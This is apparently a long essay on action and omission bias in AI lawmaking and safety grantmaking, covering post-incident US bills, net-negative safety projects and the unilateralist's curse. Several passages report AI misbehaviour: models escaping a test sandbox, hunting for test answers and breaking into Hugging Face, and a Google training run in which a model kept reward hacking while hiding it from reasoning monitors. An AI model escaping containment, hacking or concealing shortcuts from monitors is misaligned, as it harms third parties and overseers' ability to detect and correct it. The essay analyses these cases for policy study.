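# Action bias in AI policy and AI safety work

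## Action bias, omission bias and how each is measured

Action bias is the tendency to prefer acting to not acting even when acting has no better expected result. Psychologists and economists have looked for it in goalkeepers and in people answering survey questions about the environment, and it could affect any decision where doing nothing is a serious option. AI policy and AI safety work involve many such decisions. A legislature has to choose whether to pass a law after an AI system causes harm. A foundation has to choose whether to fund AI safety research, some of which could backfire. In either case, people may act mainly because doing nothing feels negligent.

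People also err towards inaction. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. A parent with this bias might refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of death and accept a larger risk of death from the disease. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer the current arrangement because it is the current one. Action bias makes a legislature more likely to pass a new law, while the other two usually make it less likely.

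Omission bias and status quo bias can favour different choices when change will happen unless someone prevents it. Suppose a company will release a powerful AI model next month unless a regulator stops it. Omission bias favours letting the release happen, because stopping it requires action, while status quo bias favours stopping it if the regulator thinks of the status quo as a world without that model.

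That last condition matters because people can often choose what counts as the status quo. Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, give the example of a Vermont ski resort that wanted to light its slopes at night. Opponents feared the lights would spoil the dark countryside, so the state allowed them for a one-year trial. Night skiing earned less than the resort had predicted, but by the end of the season most people had got used to the lights, and the state let the resort keep them.

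### The goalkeeper study

The most quoted evidence for action bias comes from football. In *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) wanted to test experienced people making decisions with a lot of money at stake. The ball in a penalty kick travels 11 metres in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the keeper can't wait to see where it goes. The keeper has to jump left, jump right or stay in the centre at about the moment the kicker picks a direction.

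The researchers found recordings of 311 penalties from top leagues and championships, and three judges marked where each ball and each keeper went. After dropping the shots that missed the goal and a few that the judges could not agree on, they had 286. Kickers sent 28.7% of these to the centre, but keepers stayed there only 6.3% of the time. Keepers who stayed saved 33.3% of the shots they faced, more than twice the rate of those who jumped left (14.2%) or right (12.6%).

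The 33.3% save rate for staying in the centre is uncertain because it comes from only 18 kicks, of which keepers saved six. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 56%, and its lower end is close to the save rate for jumping. Those 18 kicks were also unusual because ten of them went to the centre, about twice the normal share. The keepers may have been lucky, or they may have stayed because they could tell where the kick was going, but a keeper who simply decided to stay more often should expect the normal mix of shots. If the direction of the kick did not depend on what the keeper did, the same data would give a save rate of about 17% for staying and 11% to 12% for jumping. The advantage of staying would then be five or six percentage points instead of about twenty.

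If keepers always stayed in the center, kickers would adapt and all aim for a corner. Bar-Eli and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to what works best against kickers as they behave now. In a stable contest, both players would vary their choices unpredictably. The data can therefore support, at most, the claim that keepers should stay in the center somewhat more often than they do.

### Norm theory

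Bar-Eli and colleagues explain the jumping with norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, a bad outcome hurts more when people can easily imagine a better one, and they most easily imagine having done the normal thing. An earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrates this. Paul considers switching his shares to another company, decides against it, and misses a gain of $1,200. George switches and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had kept his old shares. Most subjects thought George would feel more regret. Leaving shares alone is normal, so George can easily imagine having kept his.

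Goalkeepers normally jump, so one who stands still while the ball flies into the corner looks as if he did nothing, whereas one who jumps the wrong way has at least tried. Norm theory therefore predicts action bias where people expect action and omission bias where they don't.

To check this, the researchers surveyed 32 of the top professional keepers in Israel. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying. The results on regret were weaker. Fifteen keepers said they would feel as bad as the scale allowed after any goal, and two more gave equal ratings below the maximum. Of the other 15, 11 said they would feel worse after staying in the centre and four after jumping. This difference is in the predicted direction but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

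Bar-Eli and colleagues extend their argument to governments, but label this a conjecture. When an economy is doing badly, people expect officials to "do something", and an official whose change fails can at least point to the attempt. When the economy is doing well, an official who makes a change risks being blamed for the next downturn. The same pattern could hold for AI, with action bias in the weeks after an incident and omission bias in quiet years. However, a theory that can predict either bias will fit any decision unless somebody establishes beforehand what people expected. The researchers asked goalkeepers what was expected of them, and a critic of an AI law would likewise have to find out what people expected of lawmakers.

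### Wanting to act and wanting the credit

People prefer acting for both good and bad reasons. Among the good ones, acting often works, and people learn from it. Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, call this preference a bias only when people carry it over to situations where the good reasons don't apply. They tested for it with surveys about imaginary environmental decisions. Respondents could either improve one site or keep another from getting worse, and the wording made it arbitrary which site was which. Respondents chose the improvement. Patt and Zeckhauser also observed what they term strong action bias, in which people choose a gain even though they must impose a loss to get it.

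The basic two-site question measures a preference for visible improvement rather than for action in general, since a respondent who protects a site from decline is also acting. Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021), in *Are Actions Better Than Inactions*, come closer to measuring the general preference. Across four experiments, their participants rated actions more favourably than inactions. The researchers propose that this happens when people have no other information to go on, which is rarely true of legislators considering a bill.

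A major advantage of the surveys is that respondents had no voters to please, so Patt and Zeckhauser could study the preference for action separately from the desire for credit. The two are easy to confuse in politics. A minister who backs a useless bill because voters punish silence is not showing action bias, because acting has the better expected result for the minister. The public gets a bad law either way, but better analysis might help a biased minister, while it would not change the decision of one who has correctly judged their own interests.

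In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) estimated how much American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief. They compared federal disaster spending with county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no significant effect on the vote.

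Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on disaster preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in all. From 1985 to 2004, the government nevertheless spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. Their estimates are averages, and they warn that the next project funded might prevent less damage per dollar.

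A perfectly rational president who wants votes would neglect flood defences and send money after a flood, so neither action bias nor omission bias is needed to explain this behaviour. The voting pattern also doesn't look like a simple preference for action, since building a flood defence is as much an action as sending a cheque. When Healy and Malhotra split the spending by type, they found that voters rewarded only direct relief payments, not collective relief such as clearing debris.

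Other researchers doubt that voters are so indifferent. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor argued in 2022 that legislators fail to use existing public support for preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes their argument. Both findings could be true if voters want preparedness but don't notice who paid for it. Bechtel and Mannino, whose work appears in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), trace opposition to preparedness spending to missing or false information about its advantages. If they are right, better information could change many opponents' minds.

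### Stopping after one step

Action bias suggests too much activity, but a related habit leads people to act once and then do too little. The psychologist Elke Weber noticed that people planning for climate change tended to choose only one kind of response. Some would change how they produced, others would adjust their finances, and nobody considered doing several things at once. Weber named this single-action bias. The first step relieves the worry, which removes the urge to take a second. *Single-action bias* (Wagner, 2011) gives the example of people who replace their inefficient light bulbs and move on, as though that had dealt with global warming.

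One study of the idea included experienced policymakers. The researchers asked about a carbon tax and a "nudge", meaning a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. The co-author Emily Ho told WSKG (2019), a public broadcaster in New York State, that people seemed to believe the two were equally effective, although the tax cuts emissions far more. The policymakers, all with graduate degrees, made the same error. Ho offers single-action bias as one mechanism. But if people believe the nudge is enough, that false belief could explain why they skip the tax, without any loss of motivation. The same two explanations would be possible for a legislature that passed one AI bill and then turned to other issues.

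### The evidence for omission bias

Researchers have studied omission bias longer and more thoroughly than action bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave subjects pairs of options in which one person caused harm by acting and another allowed it by not acting, with the same intentions, motives and consequences. Subjects often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or as a less bad decision, and those who did tended to think omissions do not cause outcomes. A few would accept greater harm to avoid acting. Good outcomes produced no matching effect, so subjects were not simply reacting more strongly to all actions.

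Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked subjects about vaccinating a hypothetical child. Subjects were reluctant to vaccinate because the vaccine could cause death, even though it did so much less often than the disease it prevented. They became more reluctant when told that the deaths would occur within a particular risk group, although the overall probability was unchanged and no test could show whether the child belonged to that group.

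It is less clear whether officials would behave like these subjects. In an online study described in Scientific American, 2,400 participants imagined a flu with a 10% chance of being fatal and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. Regulators also decide for other people. Role-play is weak evidence about how they would act, but it is a reason not to assume that they share a patient's reluctance to choose the vaccine.

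Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found a moderate overall omission bias of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs of publication bias. So there is better evidence that people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions than that they avoid acting themselves. That blame may be enough to make a regulator delay, even one with no omission bias, if they expect more criticism for a harmful rule than for a harmful delay.

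### Telling a biased decision from a mistaken or disputed one

None of these studies tested people who write AI laws or fund AI safety work. To call one of those people's decisions biased, a critic needs evidence about that decision, not just disagreement with it. A decision is biased when the choice changes merely because an option involves acting or not acting. Someone who acts on a false estimate is mistaken rather than biased, and should change course when the estimate changes. People can also disagree because they weigh the same facts by different values or trust different models. Patt and Zeckhauser describe economists and ecologists who give opposite advice on climate change in this way, each side convinced that it is the rational one.

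A funder could test for action bias and omission bias with a panel reviewing a project to publish tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. The funder tells half the members that the project will start unless they stop it, and the other half that it will start only if they approve it. Everything else is the same for both halves, including the costs, the expected benefits and the secrecy of the vote. Disagreement about the project affects both halves equally, because members who think it good will let it run in either version and members who think it harmful will prevent it. Action bias would make the project go ahead more often in the half that must approve it, while omission bias would make it go ahead more often in the half that must act to stop it. The funder should also tell both halves that a coin toss set the starting point, because members may otherwise reasonably infer that an earlier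 reviewer liked the project.

Nobody can run an experiment to test for action bias in a law that has already passed, so a critic has to work from the record. The strongest evidence would be that the decision-makers acted even though, by their own estimates, waiting was at least as good, and they stood to gain no credit by acting. A record with no mention of waiting is weaker evidence, because the omission may also reflect haste, or a case for acting so strong that nobody thought to write down the alternative. A bad result is weaker still, since a sound decision can turn out badly. Several decisions by the same body, all erring in the same direction by its own estimates, would be much stronger evidence than any one of them.

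## How to judge a law proposed after an AI incident

A bill that follows an AI incident may be a rushed reaction, or its sponsors may have worked on the idea for months before anyone would listen. Four questions help distinguish these cases and decide whether the bill should pass. Did the sponsors write it before the incident? Would it have changed what happened? Who will enforce it, and with what money and powers? Can lawmakers undo it if it proves wrong?

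Three US bills from 2026 make good test cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, and the models searched for the answers to the test.

Two days later, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports from every company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). It would also require safety plans and outside audits from the larger companies. The Stop Rogue AI Act, on the security of AI agents, followed in September.

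### When the sponsors wrote it

The dates on the drafts suggest that the July AI bills were written before the incident became public, rather than in a two-day panic. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was three days before Hugging Face made the break-in public and eight days before OpenAI named its own models as the cause. The sponsors already had a bill, and they cited the incident when they announced it.

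The FRONTIER Act came out of a longer public process. Its main sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft on 4 June, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes. According to ArcaMax, Obernolte said they wanted comments before formally introducing it. Seven weeks later, they introduced a revised version of its core. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), co-sponsor Scott Peters credits researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill.

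An early draft is evidence only about the provisions it contained. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while the July bill gives them 72 hours. The final text is stamped 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident may have prompted that change.

The Stop Rogue AI Act was the last of the three bills. The sponsor's announcement, Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), dates its introduction to Wednesday 9 September, while Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* gives the day as a Thursday. Either way, the bill came more than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the announcement cites the Hugging Face incident to explain why the country needs it. The slowest of the three bills is therefore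 the one most likely to be a reaction to the incident, so counting the days between an incident and a bill is a poor way to measure haste.

### Whether it would have changed the outcome

A bill that predates an incident may not fit it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors present the Kill Switch Act as an answer to the problems caused by the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI's models escaped during a structured test, and the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.)

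HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concludes that the incident would fall outside the law. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* says only that it may not qualify for a shutdown order, which seems right. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models entered Hugging Face's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which those servers were not. But it does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely rely on that phrase.

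Even with the exclusion removed, a kill switch would have done little. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert. It could have stopped them earlier if it had known what the models were doing.

The FRONTIER Act fits the incident better. It requires companies to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours, with no exception for tests. Whether a report would have come in time depends on when the 72 hours begin. If they began on 5 July, when OpenAI opened an internal security incident after the models' activity had caused an outage, the report would have reached the Commerce Department by 8 July. That was two days before the models found the login credentials that helped them get into Hugging Face.

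But the 72 hours begin only when the company knows enough to reasonably believe it has lost control. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not see the significance of what the models had been doing, although another team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. If the 72 hours had started with the alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public.

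A report also doesn't stop anything by itself. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An official reading about an outage in early July would have struggled to show such a risk. The bill's inspections, which cover models that the largest developers use only internally, would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in. A good inspector might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was leaking, though nobody can know.

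Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for tracking AI agents and detecting when they exceed their limits. OpenAI needed better detection, but according to Axios, NIST would have a year to write the standards, and most organisations could ignore them.

A bill that fails this check can still be useful. The next model to escape may be one that the public is already using, and a power to shut it down could then matter a great deal. The bill's sponsors should make that argument directly instead of relying on an incident that their own definitions may exclude.

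### Who enforces it, and with what

The Department of Homeland Security would enforce the Kill Switch Act through its cybersecurity agency. The department could subpoena documents and witnesses, and after a shutdown order it could inspect the company to check that the model was off. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

The FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official could fill in the details of the rules and demand extra inspections, but would have no subpoena power to investigate an incident. Private inspectors would do much of the work. The government would license them, and the largest developers would have to hire them. An inspector chosen by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest, and inspectors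 whose methods fail could lose their licences.

Neither bill funds its enforcers, apart from fees that would pay for the FRONTIER Act's register of developers. Congress often funds agencies through separate laws, so the omission doesn't prove neglect. But before voting, legislators should ask how many people the agency will hire to read the reports and whether those people will understand them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when enforcement is weak. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent audit of the tool for race and sex bias each year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from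 18 and notices from 13.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit report might be violating the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. Outsiders can't tell which, and that is a serious flaw in a law meant to let the public see what employers are doing.

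The city's enforcement was also weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. The auditors also made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, and most did not reach the right place.

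Local Law 144 is probably symbolic regulation, a rule that shows concern but does little to change the conduct it addresses. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) warn in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that if a legislature requires audits but doesn't pay for people who can evaluate them, it will get only the appearance of oversight. That appearance can itself do harm if legislators feel they have dealt with the problem and move on, as in single-action bias.

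The same could happen with the Stop Rogue AI Act, since its standards would bind few organisations directly. It is most likely to change conduct through government purchasing. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office says the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the standards into how they buy and use AI agents. A supplier that has to follow the standards for one large customer may find it easier to follow them for all its customers.

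### Whether it can be undone

A legislature can limit the damage from a bad law with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Neither July bill has one for the law as a whole. The FRONTIER Act does put time limits on its most drastic power, suspending a model. A provisional suspension order lapses after at most 45 days, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request is denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to court.

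Other parts of the FRONTIER Act would be harder to reverse. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. The power to raise it addresses Dickinson and Frazier's worry that fixed thresholds will soon cover many more models than legislators intended. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress will have to change the law to cover them.

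The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this provision targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single national standard would spare developers from following several sets of rules, but if it proved too weak, states could not add stricter rules in these areas.

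Colorado replaced an early AI law before it took effect. The act, adopted in May 2024, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and that August they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027.

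Critics of early legislation can point to two years of uncertainty for companies that had to prepare for rules that never applied. Defenders can reply that the long delay before the start date worked, because legislators fixed the law before it took effect. Both are right, but if the original act would have prevented discrimination, the delay also left people in Colorado without that protection while legislators argued.

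A law with a fixed start date may take effect before anyone is ready for it. Frazier's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* recommends a "sunrise clause", which delays enforcement until certain conditions are met, such as having a funded and staffed agency. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. The largest developers it covers do not have to hire an inspector until a year after the government has licensed one with the capacity to take them on. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, gives the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue its main rules, whether or not it has the staff.

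### The case against legislating quickly

Frazier blames action bias for hasty AI laws. He argues that policymakers too readily believe any law is better than none, and that bad laws long outlast the reasons for them. One of his examples is a rule that truck drivers must put out warning triangles when they park, which was written without driverless trucks in mind and now obstructs them. He and Gregory Dickinson go further and argue that doing nothing may be the best option. They would rather let courts apply existing law on matters like defamation and defective products, because judges can adapt it case by case.

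This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that legislators are biased. As Dickinson and Frazier note, elections reward visible action, so legislators may simply want the credit. Dickinson and Frazier also prefer courts, which handle some harms better than others. A court can compensate someone whom a chatbot has defamed, but compensation is a poor remedy for a disaster that kills thousands. Both authors accept that large, novel risks may need narrow and temporary laws.

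Some complaints that a law was rushed are really objections to its content. In RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush To Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026), John Coleman, a lawyer at a free-speech organisation, attacks the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on AI chatbots, as a product of Congress's "do something" energy. The bill would make users prove their age and bar minors from some companion chatbots. Coleman argues that people would lose the anonymity they need to ask about things like an abusive partner, and that the bill would let officials decide what chatbots may say. These objections are serious, but they would be just as strong however long Congress had spent on the bill.

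One analysis of AI news, internet searches and regulation from 2015 to 2025 found that regulatory events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, while news coverage of AI was at its most positive. Governments may have been responding to AI's prominence more than to its dangers. If fear after incidents were the main cause of AI laws, regulation should increase when the news is bad.

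That finding is suggestive at best. The statistical tests could not establish whether public attention led to regulation or the two rose together. Some of the later activity also began earlier. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models afterward. Good news doesn't rule out action bias either, since a politician may feel as much pressure to do something about an exciting technology as about a frightening one.

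Legal scholars have debated the same problem in finance for much longer. In *Regulating in the Dark*, Roberta Romano of Yale argues that laws passed in a financial crisis tend to be badly designed because legislators must act before anyone understands what went wrong. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its provisions included a ban on auditors selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Romano had found that most studies available at the time showed no link between such services and worse audits. Reformers had promoted the ban for years, and the crisis allowed them to get it passed. On this view, a bill deserves no special trust just because it was ready before an incident. Romano wants crisis laws to carry sunset clauses so that Congress must review them when it knows more.

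In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, John Coffee of Columbia replies that reform passes only after a crisis. In normal times, the financial industry is organised and attentive while ordinary investors are neither, so the industry can block almost anything. A crisis briefly makes enough people angry to overcome its opposition. Once they lose interest, the industry works to weaken the law. A sunset clause would make this easier, because the industry could end the law just by blocking the vote to renew it. Coffee would accept an imperfect law now, because waiting for a better one usually means getting none.

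The disagreement is about who would win a renewal vote held years later, when few people were paying attention. Coffee's worry is hard to dismiss for a law on frontier AI, because the companies it restricts are among the richest in the world and would have strong reason to lobby against renewal. Congress could instead require an independent review of the law's effects on a set date and keep the law in force in the meantime. This would provide the second look Romano wants without letting the law lapse by default, but Congress would not have to act on the findings.

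## How to judge a safety project or grant that could do harm

Even people who make a career of AI safety are unsure whether their work helps. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the interviewer asked him whether a well-chosen project was about 60% likely to do good or more like 51%. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still above even. A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which backs projects meant to improve the distant future, doubted that any such project could be more than about 60% or 70% likely to do good overall. The grantmaker warned against taking those numbers literally and thought almost anything between 50% and 90% was defensible.

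The odds are this low partly because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Over billions of years, almost any good effect could lead to a bad one. Karnofsky accepted that 60/40 was more reasonable for someone with a narrower aim, such as making the next few decades go well.

He also thought that doubling all safety work at once would have better odds than a single project, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Suppose every project independently does either one unit of good or one unit of harm. If each has a 60% chance of doing good, 100 of them together have about a 97% chance of doing more good than harm. If each has a 51% chance, it takes about 10,000 projects to reach the same confidence. But real projects are not independent. Many rest on the same beliefs about how AI will develop, and they could all fail together if those beliefs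 are wrong.

### How safety work can backfire

A project is net-negative if it does more harm than good, compared with what would have happened without it. AI safety researchers probably worry most about capabilities externalities, where safety work also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it for language models and other systems, partly to make AI do what people want. It then helped OpenAI turn a text-prediction program into ChatGPT, which set off a wave of investment.

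Defenders of such research reply that capabilities will advance anyway, so holding back safety work would only leave safety further behind. The two sides disagree about how much the research speeds up AI development and how much safer it makes the resulting systems. A funder can at least ask who is likely to use the findings first, and whether the researchers could share them with other safety teams before publishing.

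Political work can backfire by turning people against the cause. Karnofsky points out that people in global health mostly want the same thing, fewer children dying of preventable diseases, whereas almost any goal in AI has a coalition working for the opposite. A campaign that one party comes to see as hostile could make it harder to pass a better proposal later. Some funders therefore favor narrow proposals that experts can check, rather than broad campaigns to slow AI down. Their critics think this approach is far too slow for an emergency.

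Safety work can also concentrate power. If only a few organisations can build advanced AI, governments can supervise them more easily, but those organisations become more powerful. A technique that makes AI reliably obey whoever controls it would also work for someone who wants to seize power. Karnofsky thinks most AI policy either centralises or decentralises power, and so has a close to 50% chance of doing harm. He isn't reassured by the compromise of giving a government powers it need not use, because nobody knows who will be in office when it decides whether to use them.

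### A measured case of false reassurance

A safety technique can do harm by making a problem look solved. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. If developers penalise a model for reasoning about shortcuts in order to stop it taking them, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them.

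Google found signs of this in a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

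Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Google also examined a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the pressure changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that the pressure caused the extra hacking, because a model may find more shortcuts as training goes on, whether or not the training affects its reasoning.

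It was a small run and not part of any model that Google released, so the effect could differ in size elsewhere. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, raises a further concern about a released model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test for it did not yet exist. A funder considering a project to reduce a bad behaviour should therefore ask for a second measure of that behaviour, one that the training does not reward or penalise.

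### Safety money in OpenAI and Anthropic

The most disputed grants and investments in AI safety went to companies that now build some of the most powerful models. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million while OpenAI was still purely a non-profit. OpenAI wasn't short of money, since its backers had already pledged $1 billion. Open Philanthropy expected to benefit mainly from a partnership that let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

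OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft, and released ChatGPT in 2022. Critics say that safety funders had given credibility to a company that started a commercial race. The influence also proved fragile. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days.

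Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 to study safety on the most capable models. Two of its first investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also major donors to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Critics say this money, and the approval it signalled, helped create another competitor in the AI race. They think safety donors should have agreed not to help any new company of this kind, even if that meant losing influence over it.

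Tallinn replies that well-known AI founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would have existed anyway with money from ordinary venture capitalists. He gives the proceeds of his investments to safety work, which he thinks will need the money most if AI advances quickly. However, he concedes that having well-meaning investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, and that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the money may come too late if powerful AI arrives soon.

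If someone else would have paid for Anthropic, the donors can also take less credit for its safety research, since much of it would have happened without them. They could count only what they changed themselves, such as the founders' freedom from early pressure to make a profit, plus whatever they gave away from their returns. Likewise, critics can't blame the donors for the whole race if venture capitalists would have paid for the same companies a few months later.

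Settling the matter would require knowing how quickly Anthropic would have found other money and where its staff would otherwise have worked. Its staff might have gone to companies that cared less about safety, or there might have been one fewer company competing. Tallinn has tried to imagine a world in which he declined to invest and does not find it obviously better, but neither he nor his critics can observe that world.

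Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour. His reasons don't depend on whether Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere, which makes them easier to act on. They don't show that the other investors had action bias, because those investors had a theory of how their money would help. The dispute is over whether that theory was right.

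### The unilateralist's curse

A project that nine funders reject can still go ahead if the tenth pays for it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several actors can act alone, a harmful step becomes more likely because the most optimistic actor decides.

Suppose a project is harmful, any one of *n* funders could fund it, and each has an independent probability *p* of misjudging it as good. They all reject it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one funds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten funders who each make this mistake 10% of the time, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though none of them is reckless.

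Funders who read the same reports and trust the same advisers tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. If all ten always agreed, it would be only 10%.

A simple remedy is to require more than one funder to approve a project, but this also stops good projects that few people recognise as good. The table below shows how often a harmful project and an unusual but good one would be funded if ten funders decided independently, each with a 10% chance of approving the harmful project and a 20% chance of approving the good one.

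| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Unusual good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 65% | 89% |
| Two of ten | 26% | 62% |
| Six of ten | 0.015% | 0.6% |

Requiring a second approval blocks most harmful grants and keeps most good ones. Requiring a majority vote blocks nearly all grants, including good ones. The best rule depends on how bad the harmful projects are and how often good ones look strange to most funders.

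Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest remedies that don't need a vote. Funders can share their evidence before anyone acts. A funder who is alone in liking a project can also treat that as evidence of a mistake, much as the winner of an auction should wonder why nobody else bid so high. This inference works only if the others considered the project and thought it harmful. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, has sometimes liked a project but had to turn it down for legal or public relations reasons, and has tried to put the most promising applicants in touch with other funders. A funder should therefore find out why the others said no before giving their refusals much weight.

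When any one actor can veto a project, the same arithmetic makes good projects more likely to be blocked. Suppose ten companies are considering a joint warning about a dangerous flaw in their models, and each must consent. If the warning would do good but each company has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. A funder who rejects a project because one reviewer objected may be losing a good project in the same way.

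### "First do no harm"

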